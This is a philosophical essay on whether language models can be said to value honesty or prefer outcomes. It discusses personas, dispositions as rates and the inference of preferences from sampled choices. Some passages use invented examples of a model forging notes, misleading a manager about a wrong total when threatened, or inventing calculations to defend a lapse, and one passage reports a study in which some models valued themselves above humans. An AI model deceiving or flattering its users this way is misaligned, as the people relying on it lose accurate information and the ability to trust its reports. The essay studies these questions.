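The same function produces both the dutiful assistant and the professional forger, so when people say that a model values honesty, they are talking about something more like a person. Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, looks for such a thing among the things that users talk to. A system has what Chalmers calls a "quasi-desire" if its behaviour makes sense as that of something with the desire, whether or not it really has desires. Chalmers attributes quasi-desires to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and compares this to *Severance*, a television series in which employees have separate memories for work and for home.

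The entity is virtual because a conversation is not tied to particular hardware. One server may answer a user's first message and another the second, and each server handles many users at once. As *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* points out, an online shopping cart is also spread over several machines, and it is still real. Some services also switch between models within a conversation. Chalmers counts the whole sequence as one individual, which he calls a thread, while Beckmann and Butlin think the mind changes when the model does.

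Their reason is that a model keeps track of a text by storing numbers for each token, which it uses in later steps. In Llama 3 70B, an open model, the prediction after 100 earlier tokens uses 64,000 links to these numbers. Some of the stored information resembles an intention. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyme. Activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the new line, which ended in "rabbit". If a different model took over halfway through, it would have to compute its own numbers from the words alone and might end the line with "habit" instead.

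Temperature acts only on the finished scores, so lowering it leaves the stored record of the text unchanged and a plan for "rabbit" in place. On Beckmann and Butlin's reasoning, an operator who lowers the temperature mid-conversation is dealing with the same mind before and after, even though every later probability has changed.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the idea of a lasting interlocutor. He argues that ten exchanges may run in ten data centres, connected only by the transcript, and that users project a companion onto the result. Beckmann and Butlin point to the stored links in reply. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. They locate it in the exchange between user and model, where each anticipates the other. Attributing beliefs and desires to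 the character predicts the conversation far more efficiently than describing chips or neurons could, and on the view they borrow from Daniel Dennett, this is enough for the character to have them. Their position is close to Popper's view that propensities belong to the whole situation. It makes it awkward to speak of a model's values, because the user becomes part of whatever holds them.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) already described a language model as a source of characters. On this account, a model starts without any particular beliefs, and the text it receives narrows down those of a hypothetical author. There is now evidence that some characters recur and have a basis in the model's internal activity. Lu and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the internal activity for each.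 In Gemma, four dimensions out of more than 4,000 accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between roles. In Llama, it took 19. In all three models, the main dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian, near the default assistant, to roles like demon and nomad.

Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that reflects how much it favours a task. For the default assistant, activity along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model plays an evil character, it is high for phishing. So the weights seem to provide a general way to represent preference, while the current character determines which tasks are preferred. This is good evidence for attributing the preference to the character, though the weights still determine which character appears by default.

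Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates, a persona within one conversation and a persona that one model sustains across conversations. The cross-conversation persona is closest to what people mean by "Claude values honesty". Attributing the value to that persona also justifies pooling a hundred runs as evidence about one thing, provided the same persona wrote them all.

Asking the model which of these it is does not help, because its account of itself can be a product of its most recent training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models to apply the word "I" to their weights, a single instance, their whole family of models, a goal or a preference, to see whether their behavior changed.

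In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) considers the search for the interlocutor's location interesting but ultimately a dead end. Locating a propensity, however, has at least one practical use, which is to show what a lapse is evidence of. An operator learns little about the assistant from a note forged by the reckless fixer, but a good deal from one forged by the assistant.

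### Is a draw a choice?

Keshet (2026) would not attribute commitments to any of these candidates. The argument, in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, concerns moral responsibility.

1. Moral responsibility requires agency that can carry commitments.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
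4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot take their actions as their own.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A person's thought about a dog in the yard has intrinsic intentionality, because the thought means something to that person. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet calls this derived intentionality. A commitment requires the intrinsic kind. Someone who means to keep a promise understands what would count as breaking it and can admit to having done so. Hurting a bystander during an epileptic seizure expresses no commitment, and few people would blame someone for it.

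Keshet supports the fourth premise mostly by describing how models work. They learn statistical regularities among tokens without contact with the things the tokens name, and their calculations include no step of endorsing or disowning an output. Keshet argues that sampling different answers to one prompt is not choosing among them, because randomness "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". The argument also covers reasoning models, because their intermediate steps come from the same process and a score or majority count determines which output is selected.

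If valuing honesty means holding oneself to it and answering for lapses, then no language model values honesty, and the model deserves neither credit for the 97 refusals nor blame for the 3 forgeries.

Keshet is right that the random draw is not a choice. Anthropic can replace its random numbers with a secret key, and nobody would say that the key had taken over Claude's decisions. But Keshet's conclusion hardly depends on this point, since it would be the same under greedy decoding. The propensity view doesn't need the draw to be a choice either, because it places the value, if there is one, in the response distribution that exists before the draw. Keshet also states that training does not use sampling. This is true when the model learns to predict the next word, but not when it is later trained on people's rankings of sample answers. The distribution therefore partly reflects which of the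 model's own samples people approved of.

People also sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, and some of that variation may come from random activity in the brain. This would be a strong objection to the view that noise rules out authorship, but Keshet claims only that noise does not supply it. On this account, free will means acting for reasons and owning the act, whether or not the act was predictable. Someone torn between two jobs has reasons for both, and so owns the choice even if chance settles it. The real disagreement is over whether anything in a language model functions as a reason.

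Keshet argues that language models have no unified perspective. One example is a model that says in one context that people ought to keep promises and in another justifies breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) respond to arguments that infer the absence of a mental capacity from uneven performance. They argue that a capacity can exist and fail to show. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word as tokens rather than letters, and people misjudge probabilities in predictable ways without lacking all grasp of probability. The two contexts may also involve two characters, or two users who asked for opposite essays. Keshet's claim is a fair description of the weights, which serve all users at once, but it is less obviously true of a single conversation.

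Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in a brain or a machine. Keshet answers that matching inputs to outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists care about what happens between input and output, where the "rabbit" pattern arises before the model writes the line, steers it and brings about the ending that the pattern represents. Keshet can still insist that the pattern means nothing to the model, but the fourth premise then depends on a view of meaning that functionalists reject, and no measurement of a model's behaviour could settle that disagreement.

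We can use a thinner notion of value without settling this question. A system can be disposed to favour and protect something without intrinsic intentionality, ownership or blame. Grzankowski and colleagues likewise defend attributing beliefs and desires to language models, understood as undemanding states, but urge more caution about consciousness. Keshet argues that useful predictions show only how people anticipate a system's behaviour, not that the system is an agent. This objection does not affect the thinner notion, which concerns only behaviour.

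The dispositions still have to exist, however. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find a good case that language models represent the world internally, but they consider the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive.

Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions, and this holds even if models have values in the thin sense. Popper's arrangement helps divide that responsibility. The developer fixed the function, the operator chose the system prompt and the temperature, and the user asked for the note. An operator who raises the temperature from 0.5 to 1 makes forgeries about thirty times as common without changing the weights, and is responsible for the increase.

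## When does a tendency to act a certain way count as a value?

A model can be disposed to favour and protect something without being responsible for what it does. This leaves open how strong or regular the disposition must be to count as valuing. Suppose an office manager asks a model to check the total in a report due in an hour, and complains about how little time is left. The total is wrong. The model tells the manager so in 97 runs out of 100, and replies that the figures look fine in the other 3. It is not obvious whether this model values telling the truth, or what else we would need to know to decide.

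### Wanting as a readiness to act

Many philosophers treat wanting as a disposition. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a well-known version from Robert Stalnaker (1984), on which someone wants an outcome if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce it if their beliefs were true. A traveller who wants to catch the 9.15 and believes it leaves from platform 4 walks to platform 4. If the train actually leaves from platform 2, the traveller misses it but still wanted to catch it. Stalnaker defines belief in a matching way, as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A single act is not enough to identify either the desire or the belief, because someone walking to platform 4 may want the train or may think there is a café there.

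The condition about beliefs matters when someone scores a model's honesty. If a model misreads the spreadsheet and tells the manager that a correct total is wrong, it has made a mistake, but it has still acted like something that wants the manager to know the truth. An honesty score should therefore compare each reply with what the model believes, which is harder to establish than the facts.

Valuing something is broader than wanting one thing once. A traveller may want to catch the 9.15 train today, while someone who values punctuality is disposed to arrive on time at stations, meetings and dinners, and to give something up to do so. The best evidence that someone holds a value is that many of their different acts serve the same end. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated village whose residents ran on a language model. One resident, whose description included the goal of planning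 a Valentine's Day party, met everyone in the village, invited them and asked what activities they would like. It is hard to explain so many conversations without mentioning the party.

Stalnaker's account does not involve feelings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call such accounts narrow, and contrast them with wide ones that also require dispositions to have conscious experiences. On one wide account, the hedonic theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. If no language model is conscious, then none wants anything in that sense. The question about the manager's report is about valuing in the narrow sense.

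### Why "always" asks too much

The simplest way to spell out a disposition is with an "if" sentence, such as "a fragile glass would break if someone dropped it." For the model, the sentence is "it would tell the manager the truth if pressed." Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* sets out the standard account of such sentences. On that account, this one is true only if the model tells the truth in all of the most similar possible situations in which the manager presses it. The 100 runs differ only in their random numbers, so they are all equally similar, and the 3 lapses make the sentence false. "It would mislead the manager if pressed" is also false, because the model told the truth in the other 97 runs.

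If a model had a disposition only when it always acted a certain way, almost no claim about its dispositions would be true. At a temperature above zero, without truncation, every possible reply has a nonzero probability, so sampling enough replies would eventually produce an exception. Under this standard, a model that tells the truth 97 times in 100 would no more count as disposed to tell the truth than one that does so 5 times in 100.

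Blaming the random draw doesn't show that a model that tells the truth 97 times in 100 is always disposed to do so. Philosophers say that a disposition is masked when something prevents it from showing, as packing paper keeps a fragile glass from breaking. One could say that the model is always disposed to tell the truth and an unlucky draw masks this 3 times in 100, but one could equally say that it is always disposed to mislead and a lucky draw masks this the other 97 times. The philosopher John Doris, in *Character and Consistency* (2002), imagines a person whose shyness always blocks their friendliness, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who still calls that person friendly.

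### Counting cases

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), Manley and Wasserman replace the single "if" sentence with the proposal that a thing is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in "some suitable proportion" of the specific ways of dropping it. They imagine a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot, which would break only if it landed on a particular corner at exactly the right angle and with the right force. Nobody would call that block fragile. A crystal glass might survive one peculiar kind of fall and still be fragile. One glass can be more fragile than another because it would break in more of the ways it could be dropped.

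Vetter found a problem with this proposal that applies directly to sampled systems. Suppose a plate has a 99 per cent chance of breaking however someone drops it. Manley and Wasserman count a case only if the plate *would* break in it, meaning that it breaks in all the most similar situations. The plate therefore scores zero, although it is clearly fragile. The model has the same problem if a case consists of a prompt and its settings. Even if it told the truth in 97 runs out of 100 on every prompt anyone tried, there would be no prompt on which it "would" tell the truth.

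Vetter solves this by making each case specific enough to include the outcome. A case is then a complete possible course of events in which someone drops the plate, and the plate breaks in 99 per cent of these. For the model, a case is a single run, including its random numbers, and the model tells the truth in 97 per cent of runs. Manley and Wasserman had considered a different solution, which counts a case if the plate is likely to break in it. Vetter objects that this requires two cut-offs, one for how likely the plate must be to break and one for how many cases must meet that standard. It also seems to describe a disposition to have a high chance of breaking, which is not quite a disposition to break.

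For language models, though, the two cut-offs are worth having. One model might tell the truth with a probability of 0.97 on each of 100 prompts, while another always tells the truth on 97 of the prompts and always lies on the other 3. Counting truthful runs would give both about 97 per cent. But a user who asks the first model three times and takes the majority answer will get the truth about 99.7 per cent of the time, while asking the second model again changes nothing. The prompts on which the second model lies may also have something in common, such as a connection with money, which a researcher could find and a developer could use to fix the lying. Vetter allows that an explanatory benefit could justify the more complicated version, and being able to tell these two models apart seems to be one.

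### Traits as rates

People lapse too, and scholars of character had already allowed for this. Doris starts with a strict definition of a trait, on which someone with the trait shows the matching conduct whenever the occasion calls for it. Because an honest person may slip, he changes this to showing the conduct with some probability. He then requires that probability to be "markedly above chance", since one only slightly better than chance would justify no confidence. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, had already defined virtues in nearly the same words.

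A coin toss would give the right answer half the time if the manager demands a yes or no, and 97 per cent is markedly above that. But Doris also distinguishes stability (showing a trait repeatedly in similar situations) from consistency (showing it across very different situations, including some that discourage it). A hundred runs of one prompt can establish only stability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of someone we would be unlikely to call honest because they regularly lie to parents and teachers, even though they tell their friends the truth.

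Doris (1998) thinks that people are much less consistent than they suppose. Doris describes a 1972 experiment in which a stranger dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime in the coin slot, 14 helped, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not. Doris infers that people mostly have "local" traits, such as being helpful after finding a dime. Forty-one callers is a small sample for such a broad conclusion, although Doris cites many similar experiments. Paris (2017), in *Scepticism about Virtue and the Five-Factor Model of Personality*, replies that broad traits exist and are themselves sensitive to circumstances, so a recluse who socialises happily at a daughter's graduation is still a recluse. For the model, a local trait would be something like "truthful to hurried managers about totals", which predicts little about what the model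 would tell a frightened patient.

Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, treat a trait as a count of acts. On their account, calling Mary arrogant means that she performed many arrogant acts over some period, compared with a norm. To identify the acts that belong to a trait, they asked students to name things that people they knew had done, cut the answers down to 100 acts per trait, and had judges rate how good an example each act was. Forbidding someone to leave the room was a central example of dominance, and walking ahead of everybody else was a marginal one. The averaged ratings for dominance were reliable, but individual judges agreed only weakly with each other.

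The replies in the manager's 100 runs will also range from central to marginal cases of telling the truth. "The total is wrong and should be 48,200" is a central case, and "You may want to double-check the totals" is a marginal one. If 15 of the 97 truthful replies were marginal, a stricter judge would count only 82.

Buss and Craik's account fits models badly in one respect, because it depends on past acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing's actual behaviour never seems necessary for it to have a disposition. A newly trained model that nobody has run has no record of acts, but its weights already determine how it would respond to the manager. A record of acts is better treated as evidence of the disposition, as a list of throws is evidence about a die.

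William Fleeson also counted behaviour, but treated a trait as the whole distribution, with a mean, a spread and a shape. In studies of this kind, people carry a device for a few weeks and rate their own behaviour several times a day, for example from 1 to 7 for how extraverted they are being. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* reports that a typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people. According to the more recent figures in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, differences between people account for only 18 to 33 per cent of the variation in such ratings. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at around 0.9 with their averages in another. *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* had found in 2001 that the amount of variation and the lopsidedness of the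 distribution were also stable for each person.

The model's replies to the manager could be scored likewise, from 1 for inventing evidence that the total is right to 7 for an immediate and full correction, with anything from 4 up counting as truthful. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Scores in 100 runs | Truthful | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 replies at 6, 3 at 3 | 97% | 5.91 | 0.51 |
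| B | 97 replies at 6, 3 at 1 | 97% | 5.85 | 0.85 |
| C | 18 replies at 5, 73 at 6, 9 at 7 | 100% | 5.91 | 0.51 |

Models A and B are truthful equally often, but when they lapse, A is evasive and B makes things up. Models A and C have the same mean and spread, and only the shape of the distribution distinguishes C, which never lapsed. Three bad replies in 100 barely change an average, and much rarer behavior would not visibly change it.

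The method can separate random variation from reactions to circumstances more easily in models than in people. Fleeson's participants went from parties to seminars to offices, so the variation in their behavior mixes their reactions to each setting with random variation. With a model, repeating one prompt isolates the random variation, and changing the prompt shows how the model reacts to circumstances.

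### Where to draw the line

None of these accounts sets a numerical threshold. Doris admits that "markedly above chance" is imprecise but thinks this is unavoidable because traits differ. Loyalty may require unfailing conduct, while a compassionate person may pass up some chances to help, and someone who falters only occasionally may still be a coward. If deceitfulness works like cowardice, a model that misleads the manager only 3 times in 100 could count as deceitful.

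A standard set of labels would not settle the matter. In later work, Doris argues that correlations of 0.3 or below are too weak to support robust traits. Romero (2025), in *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*, finds this view compelling but objects to its reliance on conventional labels for small, medium and large effects, because they obscure how much an effect matters in practice. A rule that a model "strongly values" whatever it does 95 per cent of the time would have the same fault. Three misleading answers in 100 are a nuisance in a service that recommends films, but they come to 30 a day in a service that answers a thousand questions a day about drug doses.

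A rate also needs a baseline. Buss and Craik use a norm for the population, and Doris gives little weight to sociable behaviour at an event where almost everyone is sociable. If ten rival models all report the error in 99 runs out of 100, a model that reports it in 97 is the least truthful of the group, but if the rivals report it in 60, the same model is unusually truthful. With such a norm, a model could count as less honest just because a competitor released a more honest one. The norm would also miss a trait that everyone in the population shares, which Doris points out is possible. A more informative baseline for valuing is the same model without the pressure. If it reports the error in 99 runs when the manager has all week and in 97 when the report is due in an hour, the deadline lowers the rate by 2 points.

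There is some evidence that people take the stakes into account when they judge dispositions. *Context-dependence of dispositional ascriptions* describes experiments in which people judged a disposition to be stronger when it would show in high-stakes situations. The proposed explanation is that people add up how strongly a thing would respond in each situation, giving more weight to the situations that matter more. Suppose a model tells the truth 99 per cent of the time when little is at stake and 90 per cent of the time when much is. Its score is 94.5 per cent with equal weights and 90.9 per cent if the high-stakes cases count nine times as much.

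These experiments are about how people use words like "fragile", and a glass does not become easier to break because someone cares about it. It seems clearer to report the rates as they are and require a higher rate before trusting a model with something important. That way, people who disagree about the stakes can still agree on how the model behaves.

Comparing models is safer than making an absolute claim because it needs no cut-off. One model can be more truthful under deadline pressure than another even if nobody has decided how truthful an honest model has to be. Both models have to be tested with the same prompts, settings and scoring rule, and even then their order can change with the situation. In 100 runs of each situation, one model might report an error to a manager 97 times and to a frightened patient 80 times, while the other does so 93 and 92 times. Saying which is more honest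 overall requires deciding how much each situation counts. A comparison also can't establish that either model has values, since one weighted coin can favour heads more than another without valuing anything.

### A coin that lands heads 97 times in 100

A weighted coin that lands heads 97 times in 100 does not value heads, yet it meets the criteria of all these accounts. It lands heads in a suitable proportion of tosses, with a probability markedly above chance, more often than coins normally do, and at an average rate that stays the same from week to week. A rate alone therefore cannot show that something is valued.

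Buss and Craik could accept this, because they never claimed that traits explain conduct. In their view, calling someone dominant does not explain why she took charge after an accident, just as a propensity to refuse does not explain a refusal. Vollmer (1993), in *A theory of traits*, criticised their approach for not explaining behaviour. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole trait theory*, divide a trait into a distribution, which describes behaviour, and the psychological mechanisms that produce the distribution, which explain it. Valuing seems to need both parts, since people who say that someone told the truth because she values honesty mean to explain what she did.

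Stalnaker's definition excludes the coin because it refers to beliefs. Something that wants the manager to know the truth will say different things depending on whether it believes the total is wrong, but the coin lands heads 97 times in 100 either way. A useful test is therefore whether the probabilities shift in the right direction when the reasons for and against acting change. The invented figures below are the percentage of runs in which each system tells the manager that the total is wrong. For the coin, heads means "wrong".

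| Situation | Model that values the truth | Model that aims to please | Weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is wrong and the report is due in an hour | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| The same, but the manager has a different name | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| The same, but the total also decides the staff's pay | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| The same, but the manager threatens to cancel the service if there is more bad news | 94 | 31 | 97 |
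| The manager wants a line for a play in which an accountant misses the error | 3 | 2 | 97 |
| The total is right | 2 | 2 | 97 |

All three systems have the same rate in the first situation, where the model that aims to please reports the error because managers usually thank people who catch one. The coin's rate stays the same in every situation. The threat to cancel separates the two models, because telling the truth now risks cancellation, and the model that values the truth mostly tells it anyway. Doris would call this a diagnostic situation, one so unfavourable to the conduct that a person's disposition explains it better than the circumstances do. The different name is a control, because if it changed the rate as much as the threat did, the model would be reacting to the wording and not to the reasons.

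A value need not shift under every kind of pressure. A model that would tell the truth whatever the consequences would stay at 97 under the threat, as the coin does, so we would need the play and the correct total to distinguish the model from the coin.

One could object that a thermostat also responds in the right direction, since it turns the heating on more often in cold weather. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a similar worry about thermometers and give Daniel Dennett's answer, which is that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is justified only if this explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A sentence or two about a temperature switch explains everything a thermostat does, but if a model responds suitably to threats, plays, payrolls and hundreds of situations that its developers never thought of, "it wants the manager to know the truth"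 may be the shortest accurate explanation. Valuing then comes in degrees, and some very simple systems may have a little of what it requires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this for belief, saying that on Stalnaker's theory even a simple learning program could have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goal.

Whether language models show this kind of pattern is an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence inconclusive, though they thought models' behaviour in games was suggestive of goals. The models they discussed are now more than two years old.

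Doris offers another test, which is to ask the agent what is good about the behaviour. Someone who values honesty should be able to say something in its favour, whereas an introvert need not think that being quiet at parties is a good thing. A language model's answer is weak evidence, because its training text contains many defences of honesty that it can reproduce whether or not it tells the truth. Questioning the model after a lapse would be more informative. Suppose that in the 3 bad runs the manager asks, "Are you sure?" If the model checks again and admits the error, the lapses look like mistakes by a model that still favours the truth. If it makes up a calculation to support the wrong total, they look more like attempts to achieve some other aim.

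The direction of a shift is easier to judge than its size. A fall from 97 to 94 under the manager's threat seems compatible with valuing the truth, while a fall to 31 does not. Drawing the line between them would take a mathematical model of how the strength of a reason affects the probability of a choice.

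## What does a 70-to-30 split say about what a model prefers?

Suppose a town inherits £1 million and can either restore a marsh or repair its library. A councillor asks a language model to pick one. In 1,000 separate conversations at a temperature of 1, the model picks the marsh 700 times and the library 300 times. We need a theory of how preferences lead to choices to infer from this split how strongly the model prefers the marsh, if it does, and at least four theories fit these numbers.

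### Slips, leanings, characters and crowds

The model may clearly prefer the marsh but sometimes choose the other option by mistake, just as someone who much prefers tea to coffee may press the wrong button on the office machine when in a hurry. In that case, the 700 answers for the marsh show what the model prefers, and the other 300 show only how noisy its choices are.

Or the preference may be weak. If the model rates the two projects almost equally, a passing thought can tip the choice either way, and its slight preference for the marsh makes that choice more common overall. The 300 library answers then show how close the two ratings are.

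The answers may also come from different characters with firm views, such as a nature lover in 700 conversations and a bookworm in 300. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) explains a similar idea using the game of 20 questions. A chatbot that agrees to "think of an object" never settles on one. Its answers fit a whole set of objects, and each answer rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues think that a chatbot keeps a set of possible characters open in the same way, although they do not claim that the model explicitly represents those characters. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes the result as "a distribution over possible characters".

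Finally, the model may be predicting what people would say. Models learn from human writing, so if 70 per cent of people would restore the marsh, a model that imitates people well would choose to restore it about 70 per cent of the time. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choices helped to predict the people's. That makes the model useful for studying Americans, but it also means we may learn little about the model itself from its choices.

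Which theory is right affects how the councillor should use the model's answers. If the library answers are slips, asking several times and taking the majority will give the model's real view. If the model barely prefers the marsh, its advice is of little use whichever option it recommends. If it plays different characters, the majority answer is the view of the character it plays most often. If it is predicting the public's opinion, the councillor could run a survey instead.

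### What the percentage means after each stage of training

Which theory is most natural depends partly on how developers trained the model. Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to continue "The coin landed on" as writers would. Since people write about heads more often than tails, a pretrained model may output "heads" well over 60 per cent of the time.

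Developers then train the model on examples of good answers to instructions, which changes its task. If a user asks it to predict the next toss, it should say "heads" every time, because that will be right in 60 per cent of cases. A model that said "heads" 60 per cent of the time and "tails" 40 per cent would be right in only 52 per cent. If the user asks for the chance of heads, the model should write "60 per cent". The ideal probability of the word "heads" therefore depends on the task, even when the coin is the same.

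A 70-to-30 split over the marsh therefore means different things at different stages of training. In a model fresh from pretraining, it estimates how human writers would continue the text. After training on instructions, a model that rates the marsh as the better answer should ideally choose it every time. The other 30 per cent may come from disagreement among the people who wrote the example answers, since this stage also teaches a model to match the mix of answers in its examples.

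Wagner and Abend also warn against treating the probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it. They imagine a model that answers "Is Earth flat or round?" in the same proportions as Americans in a survey. It would argue that the Earth is flat in about a tenth of conversations, perhaps with complete assurance. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine the practice of inferring confidence from repeated answers, such as concluding that a model is about 95 per cent confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* because it names him in 95 of 100 trials. They think it quite possible that such conclusions are generally false even if models do have degrees of confidence. The same doubt applies to inferring how much a model likes marshes from its repeated answers.

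These arguments are about ideal models, and Wagner and Abend accept that their categories are coarse. Real training falls short of its goal, so some of the 30 per cent may just be left over from an earlier stage of training.

### What reward training adds

The last stage usually involves a reward, a number that scores each reply. The score may come from a second model that has learned from people's rankings, or from an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. If training simply maximised the reward, it would put all the probability on the highest-scoring reply. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the new probabilities that maximise

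$$\sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the solution, which multiplies each old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to one. In logarithms,

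$$\log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The constant $\log Z(x)$ does the rescaling and is the same for every reply to one prompt, so it drops out when we compare two replies. The difference in reward between the marsh and the library, divided by $\beta$, is the change in the log of the odds between them. Here are three models that all choose the marsh 70 per cent of the time after training:

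| Chose the marsh before reward training | Chooses it after | Difference in reward, divided by β | Training rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | +0.85 | the marsh |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | neither |
| 90% | 70% | −1.35 | the library |

The last model still usually picks the marsh, although its trainers rewarded it for picking the library. Anyone who sees only the finished model cannot tell these cases apart.

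With access to both models, a researcher can work out which of two replies the training favoured, and by how many multiples of $\beta$. The size of the reward remains unknown, because multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes. Rewards also cannot be compared between prompts, since each prompt has its own constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the formula to train a model directly on people's rankings, without a separate reward model, because the old and new probabilities together imply a reward.

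The formula is exact only if training reaches the optimum, which real training may not. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the old and new probabilities are also not enough to give the exact reward when a model acts in several steps and its surroundings respond unpredictably.

Even in the ideal case, the split depends on the penalty as well as the reward. If a model starts at 50 to 50, a certain reward difference will move it to 70 to 30. If the developers then halve $\beta$ and keep the same rewards, the odds go from 7 to 3 up to 49 to 9, and the model picks the marsh 84 per cent of the time, even though its trainers like the marsh no more than before.

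### Preference divided by noise

Psychologists met a similar problem long before language models. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone suggested that the value a person puts on an option fluctuates from one moment to the next, and that the person picks whichever option is ahead at the time. In the usual version, the value of option $x$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

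$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to 0.52 in the brackets. If both options have a standard deviation of 1, the marsh leads by 0.74 on average. If both have a standard deviation of 10, it leads by 7.4. Both pairs of numbers predict 700 marsh answers in 1,000, and so does any other pair with the same ratio.

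R. Duncan Luce's rule gives each option a score $v$ and sets the odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ at $\exp((v_x - v_y)/s)$, where $s$ is the noise scale. Odds of 7 to 3 require $(v_x - v_y)/s$ to be about 0.85, which fixes only the ratio of the score difference to the noise scale. This is the softmax formula from token sampling, with $s$ in place of temperature. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes how to get the same probabilities by adding independent noise from a lopsided distribution, called Gumbel noise, to each score and picking the highest total. So "fixed scores plus noise" and "a 70 per cent chance of choosing $x$" can describe the same process.

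A strong preference with a lot of noise can therefore produce the same choices as a weak preference with a little, and asking the councillor's question a million times would not tell them apart. Researchers usually fix the noise by convention. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, sets every standard deviation to 1 and fits the means to 12,500 comparisons. The fitted utilities are in units of noise, so a large gap between them may mean that the model has strong preferences or that its choices have little noise.

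Adding more options tests the theory, though it doesn't determine the scale. Suppose the library also beats a new car park by 7 to 3. Luce's rule predicts that the marsh will beat the car park 84 per cent of the time, and Thurstone's model with equal noise predicts 85 per cent. If the model picks the marsh over the car park in only 60 per cent of runs, neither account is right.

### Utility Engineering and what came after

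Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied Thurstone's model to 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had each model choose one outcome from a pair by answering only "A" or "B". They used about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs by default and asked about each one 20 times, 10 in each order. Then they fitted a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome and checked the results against pairs they had held back.

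For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. The fit improved as models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models, and reported that some models valued themselves above humans.

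The 92 per cent is good evidence that GPT-4o's choices follow an order. It is weaker evidence of how strong the preferences are, because the test counts only which outcome the model chose more often, so a 70-to-30 split counts the same as a 99-to-1 split. Twenty samples also give only a rough estimate of any one split, since 20 tosses of a fair coin land 14 or more times on the same side about 12 per cent of the time.

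Later researchers have mostly confirmed the order but questioned what it means. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied choices between real tasks instead of the descriptions of outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used. It also found that preferences become stronger and more coherent as models become more capable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted Thurstone's model to thousands of choices per model, and the fitted utilities almost always rose with the number of people or animals saved, as they should. But it also found a gap between these utilities and what models do.

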